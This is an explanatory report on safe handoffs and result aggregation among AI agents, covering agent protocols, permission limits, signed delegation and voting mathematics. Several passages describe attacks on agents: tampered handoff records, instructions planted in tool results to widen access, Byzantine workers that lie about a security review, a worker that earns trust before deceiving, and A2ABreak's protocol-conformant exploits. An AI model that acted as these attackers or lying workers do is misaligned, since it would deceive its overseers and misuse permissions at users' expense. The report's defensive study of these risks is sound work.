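# Handing Over Work Between AI Agents and Combining Their Results Safely

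## Handing over work and combining results: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in steps. It calls a tool, such as a database query, reads the result and chooses the next step. Developers now often split one job among several agents. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasons: each agent has less text to read, and a company can specialise, audit or replace each one separately. The drawback is that agents have to pass the user's instructions to one another, so the agent that takes the final action may have seen only another agent's account of what the user wrote.

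A *handoff* is any point where one agent acts on another agent's account of a task. The *handoff record* is the text or structured data that the receiving agent gets.

### One job from request to action

Suppose an employee asks their company's agents to draw up a contract with a new vendor and give the vendor's engineers remote access to the company's network, from 1 March if possible. Company policy allows remote access only after a security review. That rule is a *requirement*, a condition set by the user or by policy that the final action must satisfy. The 1 March date is only a preference, so the agents may give it up.

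The *orchestrator* reads the request, divides the work and writes a handoff record for each *worker* (many products call it a "subagent"). One worker decides which systems the engineers may access and from what day. The other sets the contract terms, including the start date and the deadline for the security review. Both return their results to the *merger*, an agent or an ordinary program that combines them into one decision. The system then carries out the decision by opening the accounts and sending the contract. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a version in which the lead agent merges the results itself. Combining results is generally called *aggregation*, which also covers cases where several workers answer the same question and the merger takes a vote, averages the answers or picks one.

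Now suppose the access worker proposes 1 March, as the employee asked. The contract worker also proposes 1 March as the start date, with the review due by 31 March so that the vendor has time to prepare. Each proposal looks reasonable by itself, but together they open the network up to 30 days before the review. Chen and colleagues built their test tasks around this difficulty. Every requirement they targeted spans two workers' settings, so neither worker can satisfy it alone. The merger is the first agent that can notice the conflict, and only if it has received the rule.

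*Validation* means checking a returned result before accepting or using it. A *deterministic check* is ordinary code that gives the same verdict on the same input every time. Here, it compares the access date with the review date. A *model checker* is a language model that judges whether another agent's work is acceptable. It can interpret a contract clause that no simple program could, but it needs specific criteria. Anthropic warns that a verifier with no criteria beyond "good" output will approve whatever it receives.

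### Who answers for the outcome

The orchestrator in the example uses *delegation*. It assigns two parts of the job and waits for them, but remains responsible for giving the employee a result. In a *full transfer*, the agent that hands over the task has no further part in it. If the employee had first written to a general help agent, for example, that agent could have recognised a vendor matter, passed the conversation to the orchestrator and stopped. The orchestrator would then be responsible for the task.

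Microsoft makes the same distinction in the documentation for its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building such systems. An agent that receives a handoff takes full ownership of the task, whereas an agent that calls other agents as tools keeps overall responsibility. In OpenAI's developer guide, *Orchestration and handoffs*, the first design choice is who owns the final answer that the user sees. Both companies use "handoff" only for a full transfer. This report also uses it for delegation, because a record can go wrong in either case.

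The choice also affects how much information the receiving agent gets. In Microsoft's framework, a full transfer passes on the whole conversation, while a delegating agent may send only the parts it selects as relevant, so a well-written record matters more in delegation. A full transfer still omits some information, because the framework shares the messages of users and agents but not the contents of tool calls. If the help agent had looked up the vendor's review status, the orchestrator would receive only what the help agent wrote about it.

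Owning the reply is narrower than answering for the damage if something goes wrong. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) addresses the wider question by treating delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability along with the work. Suppose the orchestrator is A, the access worker is B, and B passes the lookup of the security review to a third agent, C. In the paper's scheme, B must check C's work and answer to A for it, and cannot escape that responsibility by blaming C. A then checks B's own work and uses signed statements passed up by B to check whether B properly checked C's.

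This becomes harder as the chain gets longer. Nobody can reasonably expect the employee to audit an agent five steps away, and Tomašev and colleagues call the result an accountability vacuum. They propose a "liability firebreak", a fixed point at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority. The proposal is untested, and it depends on enforceable contracts and deposits, which two workers inside one company's software would not normally have.

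### An early model: Contract Net

Engineers were working on how to divide up tasks and return the results long before language models existed. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Reid Smith, 1980) describes a scheme by which computers in a network share out work through something like commercial tendering. For each task, one computer is the contractor, which does the work, and another is the manager, which monitors the work and processes the results. A computer can hold both roles at once, because a contractor may split its task, award the parts to others, and become the manager for those parts.

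Smith demonstrated the protocol on a simulated network of sensors that tracks vehicle traffic. One exchange runs as follows:

1. *Announcement.* Computer 25 needs signal data and broadcasts the task. Its message has four slots: a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet (it has a sensor and lies in area A), the information a bid must contain, and a deadline.
2. *Bid.* Computers with sensors rank the announcements they have heard, preferring the nearest manager. Computer 42 bids by sending its position and a list of its three sensors.
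3. *Award.* The manager chooses a set of bidders that covers its area with a suitable mix of sensors. It awards computer 42 a contract and names the two sensors to use.
4. *Report.* The contractor sends interim reports on partial results, if the manager wants them, and a final report when it has finished.

If a manager has already identified the right contractor, it can skip bidding and send that computer a directed award, which the computer may refuse with a reason. If a contractor fails, the manager can announce the task again.

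All of this is delegation as defined above, and the vendor job fits it. The orchestrator would announce "set the vendor's access" to agents with permission to use the accounts system, compare their bids, award the task and wait for a report. The lead agent that Anthropic describes dispatches its subagents without asking for bids, which is closer to Smith's directed award. Today's agent protocols, such as Google's A2A, deal with the same problem of passing tasks between programs.

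Contract Net has no rule for deciding whether to believe a report. Smith let programmers write their own procedure for accepting reports; if they wrote none, the system stored the contents. That default was sensible for a network whose parts all cooperated. However, while a manager can detect that a contractor has failed, it needs extra code to detect a wrong answer. The protocol also leaves users to decide what goes in the slots, a task Smith called difficult. Nothing in the protocol ensures that the award message includes a rule such as "no access before the review".

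### Four ways to the same bad outcome

In each of the following cases the vendor's engineers get into the network before anyone has reviewed the vendor.

**A worker's honest mistake.** The access worker receives the rule intact but finds a review for another company with a similar name. It returns a wrong result even though the handoff record was sound. The orchestrator could ask a second worker, but two copies of the same model may well pick the same wrong file. Mistakes that workers tend to make on the same questions, often with the same wrong answer, are called *correlated errors*. They weaken any method that relies on agreement.

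**Requirements can be lost in a handoff.** The orchestrator may drop the rule when it shortens the request. A less obvious loss occurs when the rule is still mentioned but no longer presented as binding. In a case from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewing agent finds that a vendor summary still lacks the security approval it needs before anyone may send it outside the company. The handoff record describes the approval as a formality to complete later, and the next agent acknowledges the gap but asks to send the summary anyway. The paper therefore distinguishes whether information is still available from whether it still restricts what the next agent may do. In its scheme, a complete record of a blocked action has four parts, which for the vendor would read: no remote access yet; security review outstanding; the security team decides; meanwhile, sign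 the contract without remote access. A record with only the words "security review pending" would omit the prohibition on remote access.

**A record altered on the way.** The orchestrator writes the rule down correctly, but an agent or program between it and the merger changes "only after a security review" to "ideally after a security review". The final decision looks the same as if the rule had been lost by accident, but Chen and colleagues insist on the distinction because the remedies differ. To prevent loss, the orchestrator should state each requirement explicitly, in a form that code can check. To detect tampering, the system needs something like a digital signature, a string that code computes from the record and a secret key and that no longer matches if anyone changes the record. Neither remedy can replace the other, because a correctly formatted forgery passes every format check,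 and a signature can't show that a list was already incomplete when the orchestrator's code signed it. An attacker can also leave the record alone and plant a false notice in a tool result, such as a "policy lookup" result stating that the requester has relaxed the rule.

**A worker that lies.** The access worker reports that the vendor passed its review on 20 February, when no review took place. Every agent received the rule unchanged, but code that compares the two dates approves the decision because the false date satisfies the rule. Only evidence from outside the worker, such as the security team's own register, would expose the lie. Tomašev and colleagues list several threats from a malicious worker, including subtly corrupted data, returned text that manipulates a model checking the work, and hidden weaknesses in otherwise good work. Researchers call a worker *Byzantine* if it may return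 anything, including lies chosen to do the most harm.

A lie and an honest mistake can both reach the merging step as the same wrong review date. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a delegator that cannot see how the work was done cannot tell incompetence from malice. The difference still matters when choosing a safeguard, because a dishonest worker can pick an error that the checks miss, whereas an honest worker's errors do not depend on what the checks cover. A high success rate against honest errors is therefore weak evidence that the checks will catch lies.

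### Scoring safety and usefulness separately

Suppose that the company installs so strict a check that no vendor ever gets through. No engineer enters the network too early, and the company has no vendors. A single safety score would rate this system as perfect. For this reason Chen and colleagues classify what happens at the end of each run:

- A *conformant commit* is a final action that the system carries out and that meets every requirement.
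- An *unsafe commit* is a final action that the system carries out although it breaks at least one requirement.
- An *abstention* is a refusal to act because a check failed.

Some runs also fail for technical reasons, for example when an agent produces no usable record. The share of unsafe commits measures safety, and the share of conformant commits measures usefulness. One share can change without the other because the share of abstentions can change instead.

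Chen and colleagues ran 48 small synthetic vendor tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The table compares a structured record that nobody checks with a signed list of requirements that code uses to check the final decision.

| Qwen3-8B, 48 tasks per row | Conformant commits | Unsafe commits | Abstentions | Breakdowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured record, no check | 21 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
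| Signed record, decision checked by code | 21 | 7 | 19 | 1 |
| Signed record, altered on the way | 0 | 0 | 47 | 1 |

Between the first row and the second, unsafe commits fall by 20 and conformant commits do not rise, so the checks stopped bad decisions without leading to more correct ones. In the third row, the system rejected every altered record that reached it, and it has the same safety and usefulness scores as a system that always refuses.

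Whether that is a good result depends on the job. Chen and colleagues argue that in access control or payments, an abstention that a person can resolve does less harm than a violation that has already gone through. For the vendor, an abstention might mean a message to the security team and a late start. If nobody is available to handle the refused cases, the same figures would be much less attractive.

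### What each kind of evidence can show

Written specifications, such as Smith's, define which messages agents exchange and who must do what. Readers can learn from a specification whether it includes a safeguard, but not how often real agents follow that safeguard.

A mathematical result holds for every system that meets its assumptions, so any dispute is about whether a particular system meets them. For example, a voting theorem that assumes independent mistakes guarantees nothing about five workers that run on the same model, because they may make the same mistakes.

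Controlled experiments can separate causes. Chen and colleagues ran the same tasks with signed and unsigned records, so they could isolate the effect of the signature. This control made the experiment less realistic. Each task has three settings and two requirements, all simple enough to express in code, and they tested no flagship model. The design also guarantees some outcomes. A signature check will reject an altered record whatever the model does, and they report that rejection as a sanity check, not a finding. Most experiments on handoffs date from the second half of 2026 and use small or cheap models, so every result should be reported with the name of the model.

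Records and reports from deployed agent teams cover larger models, longer jobs and real consequences, which these experiments leave out. But nobody can rerun such a job with one factor changed, and companies choose what they publish. For example, Anthropic warns that critical details often disappear after several handoffs. The warning comes from people who build these systems, but no count supports it.

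## What published agent protocols specify about transferring a task

OpenAI's Agents SDK is a toolkit for building several agents into one program. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents that different companies run. Both define the transfer of a task in detail but leave most of the checking to whoever builds the system.

### Handoffs in OpenAI's Agents SDK

In *OpenAI Agents SDK* (2025), Simon Willison described the toolkit as the replacement for Swarm, a 2024 OpenAI research project. OpenAI released version 0.26.0 on 24 November 2026.

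An agent in the SDK hands over a task by calling a tool, just as it would to query a database. OpenAI's *Handoffs* gives the example of `transfer_to_refund_agent`. When a customer service agent calls this tool, the refund agent takes over the conversation, so this is a full transfer. In the vendor job, the general help agent would use a similar tool to pass the employee to the orchestrator. The model decides when to make the call, but developers can write code that hides a handoff from the model until a condition is met. For instance, the company could hide the transfer to an account-opening agent until the security team's register shows a completed review.

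By default the receiving agent sees the whole conversation. Developers can shorten it with a filter, a function that takes the history and returns an edited version. One ready-made filter removes every tool call, much as Microsoft's framework does by default.

According to OpenAI's *Release process/changelog*, version 0.6.0 began packing the history into a single message by default, and version 0.7.0 made that optional. A routine update could therefore change the format in which an application's receiving agents get the history.

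Developers can also require the model to fill in a short form when it hands over a task, for example with a reason for the transfer. OpenAI's code checks the form against a template and then passes it to a function written by the developer. The template check would accept "review not needed" in a text field even if a review was still outstanding.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* says that the SDK's automatic checks, called guardrails, run on input only at the first agent in a chain and on output only at the agent that gives the final answer. Suppose the company tests the orchestrator alone and its input check works. Once the help agent is placed before it, that check stops running because the orchestrator is no longer first. An output check on the help agent won't run after the transfer either, because the orchestrator writes the reply.

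OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the real-world effect, which here is the tool that opens accounts. A check attached to that tool runs no matter which agent calls it. Developers can also mark the tool as needing human approval, and the run will then pause even if the call comes after a handoff. In the JavaScript version, however, tool checks do not cover built-in tools such as the command shell, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*. Input checks in that version also start at the same time as the model by default, so a tool may already have run when a check fails.

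### Tasks between companies: the A2A protocol

Google released A2A in April 2025 and transferred it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, that June. Version 1.0 succeeded version 0.3, which dates from July 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation, in its guide to version 1.0, reduces the protocol to four kinds of object:

- An *agent card* is a file that describes an agent: who it is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in.
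- A *task* is the unit of work. It has an identifier, a state, a history, its results, and a context identifier that links it to related tasks.
- A *message* consists of parts, each of which holds text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data.
- An *artifact* is what the task produced.

Suppose the company pays an outside firm to do the security review. The orchestrator reads the card of the firm's agent, logs in and sends a message asking for a review of the vendor. The firm's agent opens a task and eventually returns the report as an artifact.

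*What is the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol?* (Bhagwat, 2026) lists eight task states. A task starts as submitted and moves to working. It can pause if the remote agent needs more input or fresh authorisation, and it ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. None of these states means the client has checked the result. "Completed" is the remote agent's own report, and the client cannot see the tools, memory or reasoning behind it, because the designers wanted companies to cooperate without revealing how their agents work. Smith's Contract Net also left it to the programmer to decide whether to accept a report.

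An operator may sign its agent card, but the specification does not require it. Chen and colleagues point out that A2A defines no integrity fields for messages, parts or artifacts, so the format has no place for a signature on them. An encrypted connection protects a message as it travels between two servers, but not while it sits in a queue or passes through an intermediate agent. The orchestrator could therefore verify that a signed card came from the review firm, but if another agent forwarded the firm's report, A2A would give the orchestrator no way to verify that the text was unchanged.

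### What an attacker can do without breaking A2A's rules

In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) looked for harm that an agent could do while obeying every rule in A2A version 1.0.0, assuming everyone had switched on every optional protection. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 to break the specification into 929 statements and build from these a map of 37 states and 76 transitions. The models then searched the map for attacks and checked each candidate against the specification. Fifteen distinct candidates passed, and three of the researchers confirmed 11 of them by hand. When they gave Opus 4.6 the specification without the map, it proposed nine attacks, all of which broke a rule.

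One confirmed flaw is that the context identifier has no owner. Any logged-in client that learns another client's identifier can add a task to that client's conversation and receive answers that draw on it. Another is that agents declare their skills without proof. A signature on an agent's card proves who published the card, but not that the agent can do what it advertises. A rogue agent could advertise security reviews, collect the vendor's confidential documents and return an invented report without triggering any error.

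Lotfi and colleagues reported the two flaws they considered most severe to A2A's maintainers, who are working with them on changes to the specification. The researchers also wrote formal models of three flaws, and in each one the proposed fix blocked the attack. The 11 findings are probably not a complete list, because the method can confirm only flaws that its models propose. The study did not test any running agents, so it cannot show how many deployed systems have added their own protection.

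### Passing on no more authority than the task needs

An agent needs permission to open accounts or sign contracts, and it passes on some of that permission when it delegates. Several proposals require a delegate's permissions to be a subset of the delegator's. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) applies this rule to every link between users, agents and tools. Tomašev and colleagues want a strict subset containing only what the subtask requires, which can be as narrow as read-only access to particular rows of a database.

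Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, turns the rule into a calculation. If P₁ is the set of permissions held by the person who started the job, and P₂ to Pₙ are the sets granted to each agent along the chain, the last agent may use only

E = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ,

the permissions that appear in every set and have not expired.

Suppose the company now lets the access worker open accounts itself, with these permissions:

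| Holder | Vendor accounts it may open | Other permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Test server, build server, document store | Sign vendor contracts; read the review register |
| Orchestrator | Test server, build server | Sign this vendor's contract; read the review register |
| Access worker | Test server, until 31 March | Read this vendor's entry in the register |

An attacker plants an instruction in a tool result for the worker to also give the engineers access to the payroll database. If the worker tries, the accounts system refuses because the worker's permissions don't include payroll. Security researchers call a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its permissions a *confused deputy*, and giving it fewer permissions leaves less to misuse. If the orchestrator had wrongly granted the worker access to payroll, the intersection would still exclude it, because the employee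 never had that permission. Tallam notes that existing permission systems usually check only the most recent caller, so they could miss such a mistake.

The rule limits the damage to one server, but the worker can still open test-server accounts on 1 March, before the review. Preventing this requires a condition on the permission itself, so that the accounts system enforces the review rule even if an agent has dropped it from the handoff record. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists several forms of delegation that could help. *Conditional* delegation would allow the worker to open accounts only if the register shows a completed review. *Group* delegation would require the security team's approval as well as the employee's. *Depth-bounded* delegation would limit how many times agents can pass a permission on.

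Permissions are also poor at preventing harm that arises from a combination of steps. Suppose the access worker may read the register and send email. Each permission is reasonable, but together they allow it to send the review's confidential findings outside the company. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that ordinary access control cannot catch this, because it judges each action without considering earlier ones. They propose a separate program that evaluates each action in light of everything the agent has already done. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Tallam built the core of such a system. In trials of the permission code without live agents, the subset rule held every time, and each decision took a few millionths of a second.

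### Signed delegation chains

The accounts system has to know the whole chain to calculate the intersection, but under A2A each agent learns only the identity of its immediate caller. Lotfi and colleagues show how a dishonest agent could exploit this. Suppose the review firm's agent passes part of its work to a subcontractor's agent, which asks for a password to one of the company's systems. The request travels back through the firm's agent and the orchestrator to the employee, to whom it seems to come from the orchestrator. If the employee provides the password, the firm's agent can keep a copy and reuse it. Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed token that names the person who started the job and every agent in the chain, along with credentials that work only for the intended recipient.

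Researchers have designed several signed records of this sort. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of a credential that permits a person's agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. Chen and colleagues review schemes including HDP, which signs each step of a delegation, and an extension of OAuth, a common standard for granting limited access to online accounts. These signatures cover what an agent may do, while others cover payment mandates and lists of requirements.

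Tomašev and colleagues also use signatures to trace responsibility. An agent sends its client a signed report on a subcontractor's work, which might include a quality score and the computing time used. The client depends on this agent's ability to check the work, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an independent body certify the agent's checking methods. Once the client accepts the work, it issues a signed receipt that becomes part of the worker's reputation. If an error emerges after the dispute deadline, the worker keeps its payment but its reputation still suffers.

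They also want agents to delegate only work whose result someone can verify, and to split a task further until that is true. Nobody can easily verify whether a vendor is secure, for example, but the orchestrator can look up whether the vendor holds a valid security certificate. Splitting the task this way may leave out the judgement that a security review is meant to provide.

A signature identifies who vouched for a result, but the result may still be wrong. If the review firm's agent signs a report on work it never looked at, the signature chain is still valid even though the report is worthless. The record helps the company establish afterwards who was at fault and may deter some agents from lying, but it does not keep the engineers out of the network.

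### When a handoff fails

A receiving agent may be offline, refuse the task or never answer. Microsoft's *Ensure handoff reliability and context preservation* and Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS01-BP02 Design multi-agent handoff procedures with human-in-the-loop escalation* give developers rules for these cases.

| | Microsoft | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| What the receiver gets | The full conversation history and structured results | A package with the task description, completed work, stored memory and the reason for the handoff |
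| Response to failure | Retry the same agent, try a different one, or return the task to the central agent | Pass the task to another agent; after a timeout, reassign it, alert a person, or both |
| When a person steps in | After two failed attempts with different agents | When confidence is low, the stakes are high or no retries remain |
| Limits | Two attempts; three to four handoffs in a chain | A retry budget and a timeout that the company sets |

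Microsoft recommends retrying after a temporary fault, trying another agent when the first could not do the task, and having the central agent take over when failures persist. The limit on the chain's length applies even though every agent sees the full history, because a long history raises costs and can make the model perform worse.

Microsoft and AWS differ most on when to involve a person. Microsoft's rules call for human review after repeated failure. AWS also requires it for high-stakes decisions where nothing has gone wrong, so the decision on the vendor's network access would go to a person on the first attempt if the company had classed it as high-stakes. AWS treats choosing another agent and involving a person as separate decisions. Developers who merge them will either send people too many routine cases or let agents settle too many serious ones.

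Microsoft and AWS also give different advice on the record. Microsoft relies on sharing everything and warns against passing on summaries of summaries. AWS asks for a fixed template with a version number, so that the receiver can reject an incomplete package. Neither company lists a separate field for what the receiver must not do, which Sun and colleagues treat as an essential part of the record. A developer who followed the AWS template would have to put "no access before the review" in the task description, where it could be lost if an agent shortened the text.

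Both companies recommend logging failed handoffs. Microsoft illustrates the benefit with a fictional investment firm, Contoso Capital, where one agent rejected 40% of the currency tasks it received because the senders had not named the currency. The firm then required senders to name it. Because this is a teaching example, the 40% does not show how often real handoffs fail.

Tomašev and colleagues would first check whether the failed step can be undone. If it can, the system may give the task to another agent automatically. If it cannot and the consequences are serious, the system should stop or call a person at once. Neither Microsoft nor AWS includes this test in its rules, although a retry can itself do harm. If the contract worker sends the contract but loses its connection before reporting back, the orchestrator detects only a timeout, and a simple retry would send the vendor a second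 contract.

Two agents can wait for each other indefinitely while each appears to work normally, so AWS tells developers to set a time limit and automate the response. Lotfi and colleagues found that A2A sets no time limit on a paused task and does not prevent agents from delegating in a circle, so companies that use it have to add both safeguards themselves.

Each of these schemes can end with a person, who may not be a reliable safeguard. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a company's agents can produce more requests than anyone can review properly, and that a violation may already have happened by the time a request arrives. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting a person in the chain merely to take responsibility for an outcome over which they have no real control.

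### Obeying the rules with a bad result

In a protocol specification, "MUST" marks a requirement, "SHOULD" allows exceptions for good reason, and "MAY" leaves the choice open. A2A uses "SHOULD" or "MAY" for many of its security measures, so two companies can both follow the protocol even if only one signs its agent cards. Advice from Microsoft and AWS is not binding, and readers can't tell from the text how many developers follow it.

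Following these protocols fully would not have protected the company in the vendor example. Suppose the orchestrator runs on the Agents SDK and sends the access decision to an outside agent through A2A. The orchestrator checks the signature on that agent's card and grants it a strict subset of its own permissions. Its message asks for access from 1 March but leaves out the review. The outside agent opens the accounts on the test server, marks the task as completed and returns a list of the accounts as an artifact. No handoff has failed, so no recovery rule applies. Every log is complete, but the engineers are inside the network before the review. Neither the SDK nor A2A would have compared the access date with the review date unless the company had written that check itself.

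## The mathematics of voting among workers

A company that cannot check a worker's answer directly can ask several workers the same question and take a vote. In the vendor job, the merger could ask three or five workers whether the vendor has completed its security review, then accept the majority's answer. The mathematics of such votes dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, worked out how the size of a jury affects its chance of reaching a correct verdict.

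### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern form of Condorcet's result. It makes three assumptions:

- The question has two possible answers, and one of them is correct.
- Every voter is right with the same probability p, which is greater than 1/2.
- The voters are independent, so learning that one of them is right does not change the probability that another is right.

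If all three hold, the probability that the majority is right rises as the (odd) number of voters n grows, and it approaches 1. The exact value is

P = Σ C(n, m) · pᵐ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵐ, summed over every m from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where m is the number of voters who are right and C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m voters out of n.

If three workers are each independently right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five such workers, the majority is right 83.7% of the time.

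Adding two workers to a vote of three changes the result only if the first three split two to one and both new workers side with the minority. If each worker is right with probability p, the new votes correct a wrong majority with probability 3p³(1 − p)² and overturn a correct one with probability 3p²(1 − p)³. The first probability is larger whenever p is above 1/2, so the larger group does better. Below 1/2, it does worse. For example, if each worker is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of five only 32%.

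### When workers share their mistakes

Suppose every worker fails on the same tenth of the questions, perhaps because the register lists some vendors under misleading names. The workers err independently on the other nine-tenths, and each still answers 70% of all the questions correctly.

| Number of workers | Majority right, all errors independent | Majority right, same tenth always wrong |
|---|---|---|
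| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 78.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 83.1% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 88.2% |
| 21 | 97.4% | 89.8% |
| No limit | approaches 100% | approaches 90% |

Adding workers cannot raise accuracy above 90%, because every vote is wrong on the bad tenth. Those votes are also unanimous, so accepting only unanimous answers would let all of these errors through. The two columns barely differ for three or five workers, so a company could test a small panel, find the accuracy that Condorcet's formula predicts, and still be badly wrong about the accuracy of a panel of 21.

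Keeping the workers apart does not make them independent in Condorcet's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that jurors who vote in secret do not influence one another, but they have heard the same witnesses, so a witness who lies convincingly can mislead them all. Workers that run on the same model, receive the same handoff record and read the same register have even more in common.

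One possible repair is to consider each body of evidence separately. Given the same evidence, one worker's error reveals little about another's, so independence becomes plausible. But when the evidence is misleading, each worker is more often wrong than right, which violates the second assumption. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more modest theorem that allows for this if voters face helpful evidence at least as often as equally misleading evidence. Larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but their accuracy approaches a ceiling equal to the share of questions on which the evidence favours the right answer, plus half the share on which it favours neither.

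### Programs that failed together

Engineers built safety systems on the independence assumption long before anyone tested it rigorously. In *N-version programming*, several people write the same program separately, and the system compares the outputs. The Airbus A310, for example, ran two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and disconnected the system if the programs' outputs continued to differ.

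Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave students at two universities the specification of a simple anti-missile system and told them not to discuss it with each other. The students wrote 27 programs, each of which had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

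Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases.

Programs from the two universities failed on the same cases, so students sharing a classroom cannot explain the result. One mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. The angle at one of the points must be either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

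In some of the 1,255 cases, a wrong answer would not have won a vote. Each program produced 241 values per case, and a single wrong value counted as a failure, so two programs could fail on the same case in different ways. Knight and Leveson also cautioned that they had studied one small program, and that their result did not make voting useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Les Hatton, who found that using several versions can improve reliability even when their failures are not independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examines whether failures are independent in programs written by twelve language models.

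This is consistent with Condorcet's theorem, which covers only independent voters. The formula is still useful as a best case, but a company can learn how far a vote will fall short of it only by measuring the actual workers.

### Giving better workers more weight

Condorcet's workers are all equally good. Suppose instead that one worker is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, all independently. A simple majority of the three is right 79% of the time, so the company would do better to ignore the two weaker workers.

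Nitzan and Paroush found the best rule for such groups in 1982, as *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) recounts. If the workers err independently and the merger knows their accuracies, each vote should have the weight

w = log(p / (1 − p)),

and the answer with the larger total wins. The ratio p/(1 − p) is the odds that the worker is right, which is 9 for the strong worker and 1.5 for each weak one. When both answers are equally likely at the outset, the odds from independent votes multiply, and taking logarithms turns that multiplication into a sum. Two weak workers who contradict the strong one have combined odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 against 9, so they lose. Six would win, since 1.5⁶ is about 11.4. A worker that is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One that does worse gets a negative weight, because its vote is evidence for the other answer.

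The formula extends to questions with K possible answers. In the model that *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) uses, the weight becomes log((K − 1)p / (1 − p)), so on a question with ten options even a worker that is right 40% of the time gets a positive weight. The model assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely, so it poorly describes workers that tend to pick the same wrong answer. The paper also proves, again assuming independent errors, that a plain majority vote is optimal when all the workers are equally accurate, as repeated runs of a single model would be. No other weights would do better in that case, but the vote may still be inaccurate.

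### Estimating reliability without an answer key

The merger needs each worker's accuracy to calculate these weights, but measuring accuracy directly requires the right answers, which would make the vote unnecessary. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for patient records in which nobody knows the true entry, using how often the observers agree.

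If workers err independently, the merger can work out their accuracy from how often they agree, without knowing the correct answers. Suppose workers A, B and C answer yes-or-no questions and are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. A and B then agree on 74% of questions (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. To recover A's accuracy, p, from these rates, let a = 2p − 1, and define b and c in the same way for B and C. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives ab = 0.48, ac = 0.32 and bc = 0.24. Then a² = ab × ac / bc = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so a = 0.8 and A's accuracy is 90%.

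Dawid and Skene's procedure also works for more workers, more possible answers and lopsided errors. It describes each worker by a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the worker gives each answer for each true answer. In outline:

1. *Guess the answers.* For each question, use the share of votes for each answer as the initial probability that it is correct.
2. *Score the workers.* Treat those probabilities as the truth. Calculate each worker's confusion matrix and how common each answer is overall.
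3. *Revise the answers.* For each question and each possible answer, start with how common that answer is. Multiply this by the probability, taken from the confusion matrices, that each worker would have voted as it did if that answer were true. Then scale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. *Repeat.* Return to step 2 with the new probabilities, and stop when the numbers no longer change.

Suppose step 2 has produced these estimates. Half of all vendors have passed their review. Worker A reports a pass for 95% of the vendors that passed and 5% of those that did not, while B and C each report a pass for 90% of the vendors that passed and 40% of those that did not. For one vendor, A reports no pass but B and C both report one. In step 3, "passed" scores 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.020 and "not passed" scores 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.076. The procedure therefore gives "not passed" a probability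 of 79% and rejects the majority's answer, because B and C often report passes that never happened.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared Dawid and Skene's method with a majority vote in a simulation with 1,500 questions and 12 artificial raters. Five raters were good, five were mediocre and two were worse than chance. Dawid and Skene's method recovered six to seven percentage points more correct answers than the majority vote. Without the two bad raters, the advantage was about three points. The bad raters were unreliable but not deliberately deceptive. A deceptive worker could answer honestly until it had earned a high weight, then start lying.

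Shared mistakes do more damage here than in a plain vote, because the method treats agreement as a sign of quality. Return to A, B and C, and suppose that B and C now make many of the same mistakes, so that they agree on 80% of questions instead of 62%. Nobody's accuracy has changed, but the calculation from agreement rates now gives very different results:

| Worker | True accuracy | Estimate, independent errors | Estimate, B and C share mistakes |
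|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 97% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 82% |

The best worker now appears to be the worst, and its vote would get the smallest weight.

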